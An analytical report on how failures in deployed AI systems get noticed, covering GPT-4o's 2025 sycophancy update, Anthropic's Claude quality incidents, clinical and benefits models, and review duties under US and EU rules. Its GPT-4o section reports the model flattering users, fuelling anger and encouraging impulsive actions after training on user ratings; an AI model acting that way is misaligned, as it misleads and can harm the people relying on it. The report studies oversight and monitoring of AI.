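In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while.

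The company had to decide whether a few subjective doubts justified holding back the update. It released the update, mainly because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update's training helps explain why the A/B test was reassuring. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also use these ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on the same ratings counts it as an improvement. This is Goodhart's law again, and the problem was harder to detect because the test relied on the same flawed measure as the training.

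The testers' judgement was more independent and, in this case, more accurate, but it was also vague. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

Such doubts deserve less weight if testers often have them about updates that turn out well. If bad updates are rare, most of the doubts may be false alarms, as with LLM judges' warnings about rare faults. A company might still choose to delay every update that testers doubt, since a delay usually does less harm than a bad launch. OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to estimate how often its testers' doubts are justified.

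OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of the model on Friday, April 25, and spent the weekend watching early usage, internal signals and user comments. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests to its launch process for sycophancy, which people had only half-noticed before. It also said it would block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results looked good. The second promise covers failures that nobody has learned to measure yet, but it will be harder to keep, because the people who want to launch will usually have more precise numbers than the people who object.

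### Users who noticed before the tests did

Anthropic's users began complaining about worse answers from its model, Claude, in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model:

- From August 5, some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts.
- From August 25, an error on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into computer code.
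- A change to the way Claude picks each word, also made in late August, exposed a hidden bug that could make the software drop the most likely word.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one version of Claude. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the seemingly routine change.

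A hypothetical example shows why a small fault is hard to measure, though easy to notice. Suppose Claude normally answers 90% of requests well, but only 60% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate drops from 90% to 89.76%. To detect that drop reliably, Anthropic would have to grade roughly 250,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate drops to 85.2%, and about 740 answers from each period would be enough.

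A user could get poor answers throughout a conversation, because once one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic says its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also wasn't running its quality tests continuously on the live systems. A test on a healthy server would have missed the routing fault.

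Human investigators also had difficulties. The bug that dropped words came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. An earlier workaround had also hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when staff can read conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback. Reviewers at a benefits agency would face a similar conflict, since the medical files they most need to read are also the most private.

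The early complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing on September 4, which reached all of its own platforms by September 16. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records it as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

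Users reported problems that Anthropic's tests hadn't picked up, and their specific examples helped engineers separate the three faults, though the users didn't diagnose the faults themselves. In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests, promised to run them continuously on live systems, and asked users to keep reporting problems.

### What software found in 2026

In the spring of 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse, and users reported the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's own use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced what users were reporting.

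One of the changes was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers, because some users had found the wait too long. Anthropic had correctly predicted from its tests that answers would be slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users then told the company they would rather wait, and it reversed the decision on April 7. Anthropic had misjudged what its customers wanted, but no monitor had failed. Periodic reviews are supposed to cover this kind of question.

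The other two changes provide the best evidence for automated checking in any of these cases. On March 26 a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic's staff had not noticed the problem while using the product. During the investigation, the company gave the same code to Claude Opus 4.7, which found the bug, and to its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which did not.

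On April 16 Anthropic told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of automated tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure of quality, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

In both cases software found something that skilled people had overlooked, but no monitor raised an alarm by itself. Engineers ran the tests during an investigation that users' complaints had started, and Opus 4.7 was reviewing code that the company already knew to be faulty. To judge the model's value as a routine reviewer, Anthropic would need to know how often it reports bugs in sound code. The broader tests were available in principle before the release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set every time it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, which may catch the next fault of this kind before it reaches users.

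OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work on a task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. As with GPT-4o, real use exposed the failures, but this time OpenAI had limited that use to some of its own staff.

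The 2026 cases therefore change the overall findings only slightly. Automated checks have become better at locating a fault once someone suspects one, and they can now read code better than human reviewers. In the Claude Code case, though, users were still the first to suspect a fault.

### How long the warnings took to work

The first warning often came well before the correction:

| Failure | Time until the first known warning | What happened next |
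|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | About 2 years (nurses), 3 years (published study) | New version in 2022; over 100 organisations still on the old one in 2025 |
| Dutch nationality indicator | At least 13 months | Office removed it 18 months later |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Testers had doubts before launch | Rollback began 4 days after the rollout started |
| Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | Complaints began within days | First fix about a month after the fault began |
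| Claude Code's lower default, 2026 | Complaints began soon after the change | Anthropic reversed it after about a month |

De-Arteaga and colleagues don't date the discovery of the hotline's fault, so it is missing from the table.

Faster detection would not have prevented most of these delays. The Dutch tax authority misinformed its regulator, many hospitals kept a model after researchers had published its weaknesses, and OpenAI overruled its testers. The chatbot companies corrected their mistakes sooner partly because they could restore an earlier version within hours or days. A hospital or benefits agency that buys its software may have no earlier version to restore, and its staff may have come to depend on the current one.

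The warnings came mostly from nurses, customers, researchers and whoever alerted the Dutch regulator, not from official reviewers. The exception was OpenAI's testers, who were reviewing a new version before launch. None of these accounts describes a scheduled review of a running system discovering the failure. The Michigan study comes closest, since its researchers compared a year of results with their own definition of success, which a periodic review could also do. People did notice these failures, but that falls far short of showing that a review every six or twelve months would have found them.

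These people each had information that the existing measurements left out. The nurses had to answer the alerts, the screeners heard the calls, and Claude's users could tell whether their own code worked. A periodic review could collect this kind of information by interviewing staff and reading complaints.

### Failures that never become public

Both field studies cover few places. The 2021 sepsis study used one university health system, and the model's accuracy varies widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside checks of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread probably comes from different definitions of sepsis, but the first version's AUCs also ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the 2026 study, which used one definition throughout. A hospital that assumed Michigan's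 AUC of 0.63 applied to its own patients could greatly overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy.

The hotline study covers one county, one fault and a group of screeners who had all the advantages already described. It also treats the recalculated score as correct, although that score is only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs. The social workers' decisions are a better standard, but they exist only for reports that screeners sent for investigation, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

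The company accounts show that people sometimes catch failures that measurements miss, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the published cases may not be representative. Suppose a company has 100 faults in a year, its monitors catch 95 before any user notices, and it publishes an explanation of only the other five. Every published case would show users succeeding where monitors failed, even though the monitors caught most of the faults. The accounts also leave out failures that neither people nor software noticed.

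Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Popular chatbots always draw complaints, and testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off. After a failure, the company looks for earlier signs and finds the complaints that fit. Hindsight is less of a concern with the Dutch decision, because the regulator dated its evidence from official records and the minister did not dispute it.

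An organisation could avoid the problem by having reviewers write down their doubts, and how confident they are, before anyone knows how a system will perform. After a few years, it could count how many doubts were justified and how many failures occurred that no reviewer had raised doubts about.

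## What laws and official guidance require of reviews

Several official texts call for scheduled reviews, or something close to them, though no such review uncovered the failures in the sepsis alarm or the Dutch benefits model. OMB, the White House budget office, set rules for US federal agencies in the memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Vought replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, the source of the definition of high-impact AI. For US banks, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

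The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for organisations that develop or use AI.

| Text | Who reviews | How often | How independently | Power to stop | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced) | Agency staff and an internal authority | At least yearly, and after significant changes | Authority had no direct part in development or operation | Agency had to stop if it couldn't reduce risks enough | Impact assessment, proof of safeguards |
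| M-25-21 | Agency staff; a separate reviewer for the impact assessment | "Periodic", on the agency's own schedule | Separate reviewer had no part in development | Agency must stop if it lacks the safeguards or can't reduce risks | Impact assessment, reviewer's comments, signed risk acceptance |
| SR 26-2 | Objective experts | Depends on the model | "Sufficient independence" | Experts need enough standing to get changes made | List of models, recommendations, responses, exceptions |
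| AI Act, provider | Provider's staff | Throughout the system's life | No rule in Article 72 | Must build in a way to halt the system | Monitoring plan and data |
| AI Act, deployer | People the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | No rule in Article 26 | Must suspend use if the system may present a risk | Logs, for at least six months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management | At planned intervals | Impartial internal auditors | Management decides on changes | Results of the review |

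### From a yearly review to a "periodic" one

OMB told agencies to review any AI system that affected people's rights or safety. They had to do this at least once a year and after any significant change to the system or its setting. Reviewers had to check whether the setting, risks, benefits and agency's needs had changed, and whether the safeguards were still enough. They also had to test the system again under real conditions. Someone in the agency who was not directly involved in building or running the system then had to consider the results.

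At the hypothetical benefits agency, a review like this should have reopened the question of the 8% error limit once the backlog was gone.

Vought kept the review but dropped the yearly minimum. Agencies must now carry out testing and "periodic human review" of their AI, "where feasible". The review also has a narrower purpose of finding harm to the system's performance and security, including effects that may violate privacy or civil rights law. Vought does not ask reviewers to assess whether the agency still needs the system.

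The memorandum doesn't define "where feasible", which could excuse an agency from the testing, the review or both. A benefits agency with a growing backlog could argue that it can't spare senior examiners to re-decide 400 claims a month. But examiners are likely to sign recommendations fastest when the backlog is growing, so that is when the agency most needs the check.

Other parts of M-25-21 make up for some of this. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system it must complete an impact assessment, and it must update the assessment periodically. The assessment has to cover:

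- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the way the agency works now;
- the quality of the data and whether it suits that purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce any harm;
- a schedule for reassessing the system, including after significant modifications;
- costs and expected savings;
- the comments of an independent reviewer;
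- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The agency therefore has to address the question of purpose again in the impact assessment and state its own interval for reassessment. The memorandum sets no maximum, so an agency that scheduled its next reassessment five years away would arguably comply.

The independent reviewer must work in the agency and must not have been involved in developing the system. The reviewer looks for gaps in the impact assessment, and the agency must pass the comments to whoever decides whether to accept the risk, but the reviewer cannot veto that decision. OMB's yearly review also excluded people involved in operating the system, but Vought does not. A manager who has run the benefits model for three years could therefore serve as its independent reviewer today, even though a bad finding would reflect on their own work.

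Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to run a system despite its known risks. Vought wants a trained official at the lowest appropriate level to make it, preferably the one accountable for the programme's results. At the benefits agency, that might be the head of disability claims, who knows better than anyone the harm that delays and wrong refusals do but is also under the most pressure to clear the backlog. The reviewer's written comments at least make it hard to claim later that nobody had raised a problem.

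### Waivers and the duty to stop

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, but must first find in writing that following the rule would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Vought requires the officer to make this decision personally, report it to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

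Oddly, this means an agency that waives the periodic review has to revisit its waiver every year, while one that keeps the review can choose a longer interval.

Small pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where feasible. People who may encounter the AI must also be able to opt out when possible.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards for high-impact AI. They must safely discontinue any system that doesn't comply and stop using any system whose risks they can't properly reduce. The first of these two duties is easier to enforce because an outsider can check whether a signed impact assessment exists, while people can disagree for years about whether a 7% error rate counts as a properly reduced risk.

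M-25-21 makes it much harder than M-24-10 did to show that an agency has skipped its periodic review. An auditor would have to show that a review was feasible and that the agency had waited too long, whereas under M-24-10 it was enough to show that the agency had done no review in the past 12 months. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant couldn't rely on it alone to demand a review.

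### Banks and effective challenge

Banks used statistical models to make loans long before most agencies had any AI, and bank regulators have thought about reviewers for longer. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the main text of SR 26-2, keeps the idea of effective challenge from the 2011 guidance it replaced, SR 11-7. Effective challenge is critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

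Each of the three conditions rules out a different kind of ineffective reviewer. A lawyer with no statistical training may not understand why a credit model fails, and the person who built the model may not want to find out. A junior analyst may understand the failure but lack the standing to be heard. The University of Michigan's researchers may have lacked only that standing, since their hospital kept the old sepsis alarm for years after they published.

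SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, when a bank validates a model (checks that it works as expected and finds its limits) depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, the available data and other practical constraints. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validating it if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limits and considers restricting its use.

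The Federal Reserve judges a validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators work in the organisation, so a bank doesn't necessarily need a separate department. Internal auditors can then check whether the process is rigorous without repeating the validation. This extra check seems sensible given how often people in the experiments missed errors.

Two further points would be useful well beyond banking. The first is that banks should consider their models together as well as individually, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If the benefits agency also used its summarising software for housing claims, a fault could affect both programmes, and separate reviews might each treat it as a small local problem. The second is that banks should validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal the code. Hospitals that had done this with the first sepsis model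 would have learned much sooner how it performed on their own patients.

However, the guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. If a bank scores loan applications with a conventional model and summarises applicants' documents with a language model, the guidance covers only the scoring. The Federal Reserve still expects the bank to work out suitable controls for the summaries. One argument for the exclusion is that much of the guidance is about comparing numerical estimates with real outcomes, and a summary has no single outcome to compare it with. But the exclusion means the guidance doesn't cover the systems banks have the least experience with.

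The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A reviewer who followed this definition closely would give most attention to bad loans and little to wrongful refusals, which mainly harm applicants. Fair-lending law protects some of these applicants, but it is a separate obligation.

SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is not enforceable in itself. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The risk of such action gives a large bank some reason to validate its models, but it could skip a validation without penalty if nothing went wrong.

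### How the AI Act splits the work

The AI Act's category of high-risk systems overlaps heavily with the US idea of high-impact AI. Article 14, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its outputs, override them and bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

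Article 14 mostly concerns oversight of individual cases. It also calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest demand, given how little reminders and training helped students in the experiments. A system that required examiners to open the medical file before seeing the recommendation would probably reduce this bias more than awareness would, and Article 14 allows providers to build one.

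According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, they must suspend its use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. They must inform these parties immediately after a serious incident.

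The duty to suspend is stronger than anything in SR 26-2, but it depends on a judgement about risk. Suppose a European hospital found, as Michigan did, that its sepsis alarm missed two-thirds of cases. The hospital could argue that a weak alarm was safer than none if doctors treated it as an extra prompt, but the same miss rate would be dangerous if they relied on the alarm and had stopped looking for sepsis themselves. To judge the risk, the hospital would have to study how its staff used the alarm as well as how accurate it was.

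Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many reviews. Half of the year's logs could be gone by the time of a yearly review, and a disability claimant may win on appeal more than a year after the refusal. By then a reviewer could no longer check whether the summary had left out the therapist's notes. A benefits agency would have a good argument that the system's purpose requires longer storage, although medical data also creates privacy reasons to delete logs early.

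Providers have their own duty to monitor high-risk systems, set out in its amended form on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. They must follow a written plan to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

This division of work makes sense because a provider can compare hundreds of hospitals, while each hospital knows what happened to its own patients. It depends on providers and hospitals exchanging information. Article 72 covers data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". If hospitals report only complaints and serious incidents, the provider will see few of the cases in which the alarm should have sounded but didn't.

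None of these three articles sets a deadline for people to examine the whole system and decide whether to keep it. Article 9 requires providers to review their risk management regularly, but it also sets no interval. The European Commission adds that banks and other financial institutions that deploy these systems meet their monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

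### When the European duties begin

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce them. The dates now in force are:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
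| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption to a whole type of system, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged older model without meeting the new requirements. A government benefits office that installed a model before December 2027 can also run it for more than two and a half years after that date without meeting them.

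Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the amendment did not change its starting date of August 2, 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because providers are supposed to monitor whether high-risk systems comply with requirements that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed too. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The template was going to be binding, but it will now be voluntary so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organisations.

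### A management standard and a medical law

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires top management to review the organisation's AI management system at planned intervals. The management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, so the review covers how the organisation manages AI rather than the AI itself. Managers could correctly conclude that the benefits agency has good procedures without anyone having read a claim.

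Other parts of the standard apply more directly to individual systems. An organisation that adopts it must repeat its risk and impact assessments when significant changes are coming or at planned intervals, which it again chooses itself. Its internal auditors must be impartial. An outside body can certify that the organisation follows the standard, which shows that it plans and records its reviews but not that the reviews find any problems.

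European medical law is more specific. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to update a safety report at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk ones. The report must conclude whether the device's benefits still justify its risks. The manufacturer writes it, so this is not an independent review. The regulation covers medical software as well as physical devices, and the European Commission notes that providers of AI in such products can build their Article 72 monitoring into their existing system.

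### What a thin review could get away with

The texts all call for written records and allow for more effort where the risks are greater, and each gives somebody a duty or the standing to change a system that isn't working. They are much less clear about what reviewers should do.

An official at the benefits agency could open the dashboard once a year, see that nearly every measurement is within its limit, and write a page saying so. This would be a periodic human review and might well satisfy M-25-21, but it would find almost none of the failures that the dashboard misses. M-24-10 would have prevented the worst of this, because it required new tests under real conditions and an authority from outside the system's operation. Even so, OMB did not specify how many cases a reviewer should read.

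The main texts also do not require organisations to measure how many failures their reviewers miss. Under these texts, having a competent, independent reviewer counts as a safeguard on its own. Experiments on automation bias suggest that such reviewers are less reliable than this implies. An organisation could get some idea of how far to trust a review that finds no problems by planting errors or by having a second reviewer check the same claims separately.

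The vague wording can reasonably be defended. M-25-21 covers benefit claims, industrial robots and the safety of dams, and a rule about sampling 400 claims would be useless for a dam. A general text has to use words like "appropriate" and leave the rest to people who know the field. But the organisation under review then usually decides what is appropriate.

### Should reviews have a fixed interval?

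Both US texts replaced a yearly minimum with a flexible schedule. Vought wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens and keep precautions proportionate to risk. The Federal Reserve cited 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and argued that the right practices vary with a bank's models and risks.

Some arithmetic shows how much an organisation could gain from this. Suppose an agency has 60 high-impact systems and enough staff for 60 reviews a year. A fault harms 200 people a month in ten of the systems and ten people a month in the other 50. Each system develops one fault a year at a random time, and the next review always finds it.

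If the agency reviews every system yearly, a fault lasts six months on average and the faults from one year harm 15,000 people. If it instead reviews the ten riskiest systems every four months and the others every 20 months, it still carries out 60 reviews a year, but the number of people harmed falls to 9,000.

The flexible schedule works only if the agency knows which systems are riskiest. If its ranking is no better than chance, an average of about 21,700 people are harmed, compared with 15,000 under yearly reviews. Real rankings will be better than chance, since agencies can tell that refusing benefits matters more than sorting post. But the Dutch benefits office would probably not have ranked its model as dangerous, because the model selected only 100 applications a month for staff to check.

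Reviewing a system whenever it changes has a similar weakness. Vought defines a significant modification as one that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, so that earlier evaluations become misleading. Often nobody knows whether the impact has changed until someone reviews the system. When the benefits agency began to receive more medical files as structured records, the change looked harmless, and staff would have had to notice the missing therapy notes before they could call it significant. Some faults, such as the discriminatory nationality indicator, exist without any later modification.

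Reviews at fixed intervals don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. They are also harder to postpone quietly, and an outsider can check the dates to see whether they happened on time.

Regular review also limits how long a fault can last. If each yearly review has a 60% chance of catching any given fault, including one that earlier reviews missed, the average fault lasts 14 months. With half-yearly reviews, it lasts seven. A fault that wrongly denies 200 people a month would then cause an average of 1,400 wrong denials instead of 2,800. But some faults are hard to see, and reviewers who use the same method will miss them every time. More frequent reviews do little to catch those faults, and the agency would do better to change what its reviewers read.

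Critics of fixed intervals are right that a year between reviews is far too long for some systems. Claude's three faults in 2025 began and ended within about six weeks, so a yearly review could only have studied them afterwards. Fixed intervals can also become a target. If the budget office judges agencies by the share of systems they review on time, staff will be tempted to do 60 quick reviews instead of 40 careful ones.

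Setting a maximum interval between reviews and requiring earlier ones after significant changes avoids most of these problems. OMB required this in 2024, with some flexibility, because chief AI officers could waive a requirement that seriously impeded critical work. The medical device law takes another approach and sets a longer maximum for less risky products.

Keeping a maximum interval between reviews seems right to me for high-impact AI. An agency has already considered risk when it puts a system in this category, and an official can explain in writing why a particular system needs less attention. The case for setting the maximum at one year is weaker, because none of the experiments or field studies compares different intervals. To start filling that gap, agencies could record both when each fault began and when a reviewer found it, then estimate how much harm an earlier review could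 have prevented.

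## What surveys and official audits say about practice

Journalists, auditors and researchers have tried to find out how many organisations actually review their AI, which written rules alone don't show. They have mostly read what organisations publish or asked the people who work there. Both methods can mislead, because an organisation may have carried out a review without recording it, or filled in every box on a form without learning anything about the system.

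### Federal agencies after the April deadline

US agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the federal safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using the systems. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress and read their AI inventories, the public lists of how each agency uses AI. Agencies with high-impact systems were at very different stages:

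| Agency | High-impact uses | Reported state of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | All nine fields on safeguards filled in |
| Labor | 1 | All in place |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring procedures and independent review unfinished |
| State | 2 | Some in place, no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Some still missing |
| Energy | None deployed, after reclassifying two | Not required |

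NASA's entry is a reason to trust agencies' inventories more than their statements. A spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's inventory, staff were still developing the monitoring procedures and nobody had completed the independent review.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields for each of its 90 systems, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. An outsider can confirm that all 810 entries exist, but not whether anyone tested a tool on enough patients to know how often it misses a cancer. The department also retired four other high-impact systems or returned them to pre-deployment. If the deadline prompted this, it affected the department's use of AI as well as its paperwork.

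The Department of Energy removed two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may be fair corrections, since a general office assistant is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But an agency no longer has to review a system once it makes this change, so someone with nothing to gain should check the decision. The IRS, the US tax agency, has a written policy for such a check, under which a senior AI official reviews decisions that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact and can override them.

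FedScoop found very few waivers. In one, the Department of Energy's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department doesn't class the tool as high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver. Anex-Ries, the analyst who objected to the narrow reading of "principal basis", told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and would then help show how well the safeguards are working.

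The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security runs some of the most controversial systems, such as Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them from a biometric database. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days. The public had no evidence that the department had done its reviews, though the missing inventory doesn't prove that it skipped them.

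Even an up-to-date public inventory leaves systems out. GAO's March 2026 report on the IRS, *Artificial Intelligence*, found 126 active AI uses in the agency's internal list as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from publication, so the public inventory would include fewer than half.

### Missing documents and missing reviews

The Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS could go beyond the public inventory by interviewing staff and asking for their records. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five AI uses had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had no testing documents.

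The four systems without documents may still have been tested. Programme managers and data scientists told the inspector general that they had been checking the quality of the data, and the unit in charge said the same. The finding covers only records, so it doesn't show how good the checks were. Five cases are also too few for a reliable percentage. Even if the inspector general had picked them at random from a long list, the true share without documents could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

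The missing documents still matter. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency's senior examiners re-decide 400 claims and record only that the model passed. Next year's reviewers couldn't tell whether the error rate had risen or whether the sample had included anyone with depression. They would also have to trust their colleagues that the test took place, and the Dutch tax authority's false statement to its regulator shows why that is risky. IRS officials acknowledged that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they hadn't made better records a priority.

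The IRS may also have missed some reviews, although its policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. In late September, nearly six months after the deadline, the agency promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using. It was responding to the inspector general's recommendation that it follow the federal safeguards.

Officials sometimes don't know whether anyone will monitor a system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Department of Defense, covers uses including automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI use. Seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know. Four said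 their offices had not identified the system's operational risks.

The three respondents who didn't know may have had colleagues with a monitoring plan, and the seven who said yes were describing what they intended to do. GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these answers are across a department with at least 378 AI uses. Still, GAO asked the offices that had these systems, and it is worrying that three of the ten couldn't say whether a monitoring plan existed.

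### How many hospitals check their models

Surveys of hospitals have much larger samples. The American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey includes questions about predictive models such as sepsis alarms. Hospitals report how many of their models they have tested for accuracy and bias on their own patients' data, and how many they monitor after deployment.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed answers from 1,752 hospitals that used such models in 2024. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, compared answers from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the share of model-using hospitals that reported each check for most or all of their models:

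| Check | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after deployment | not reported | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The two sets of figures for 2024 come from the same survey. They probably differ because the researchers defined "hospitals that use models" and handled incomplete answers differently. In both sets, more than 40% of these hospitals did not monitor most of their models after deployment.

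Everson and colleagues found that 47% of hospitals did all three checks for most of their models, while at 33% none of the checks covered most models. Hospitals in the second group may still have checked some models, because the researchers grouped the answers "none", "few" and "some" together.

The growth in testing is good news, but these figures don't cover what the tests found or whether anybody acted on the results. A hospital still counts as having checked a model if it gets a poor result and keeps using the model, as the University of Michigan's did with its sepsis alarm.

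These figures may also be too high. One person answered for each hospital, and most people would rather not report that their employer doesn't test its medical software. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural or independent. Both sets of researchers adjusted for such differences, but adjustment can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no checks to report.

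Huang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect who filled in the survey. But if nobody at a hospital knows who made a model, staff will struggle to report a fault to the provider or to find out when the model has changed.

Hospitals have been adopting generative AI, such as language models, much faster than predictive AI. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. For generative AI, the share was 31.5% in 2024, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that it had reached 61% in 2025. A third of hospitals were using AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers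 between nurses. These summaries could leave out important facts, as the benefits agency's could.

Everson and colleagues' figures suggest that some early adopters were poorly prepared. Among hospitals that used predictive models and had already added a language model to their record systems, about 23% did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, which are easier to check than summaries.

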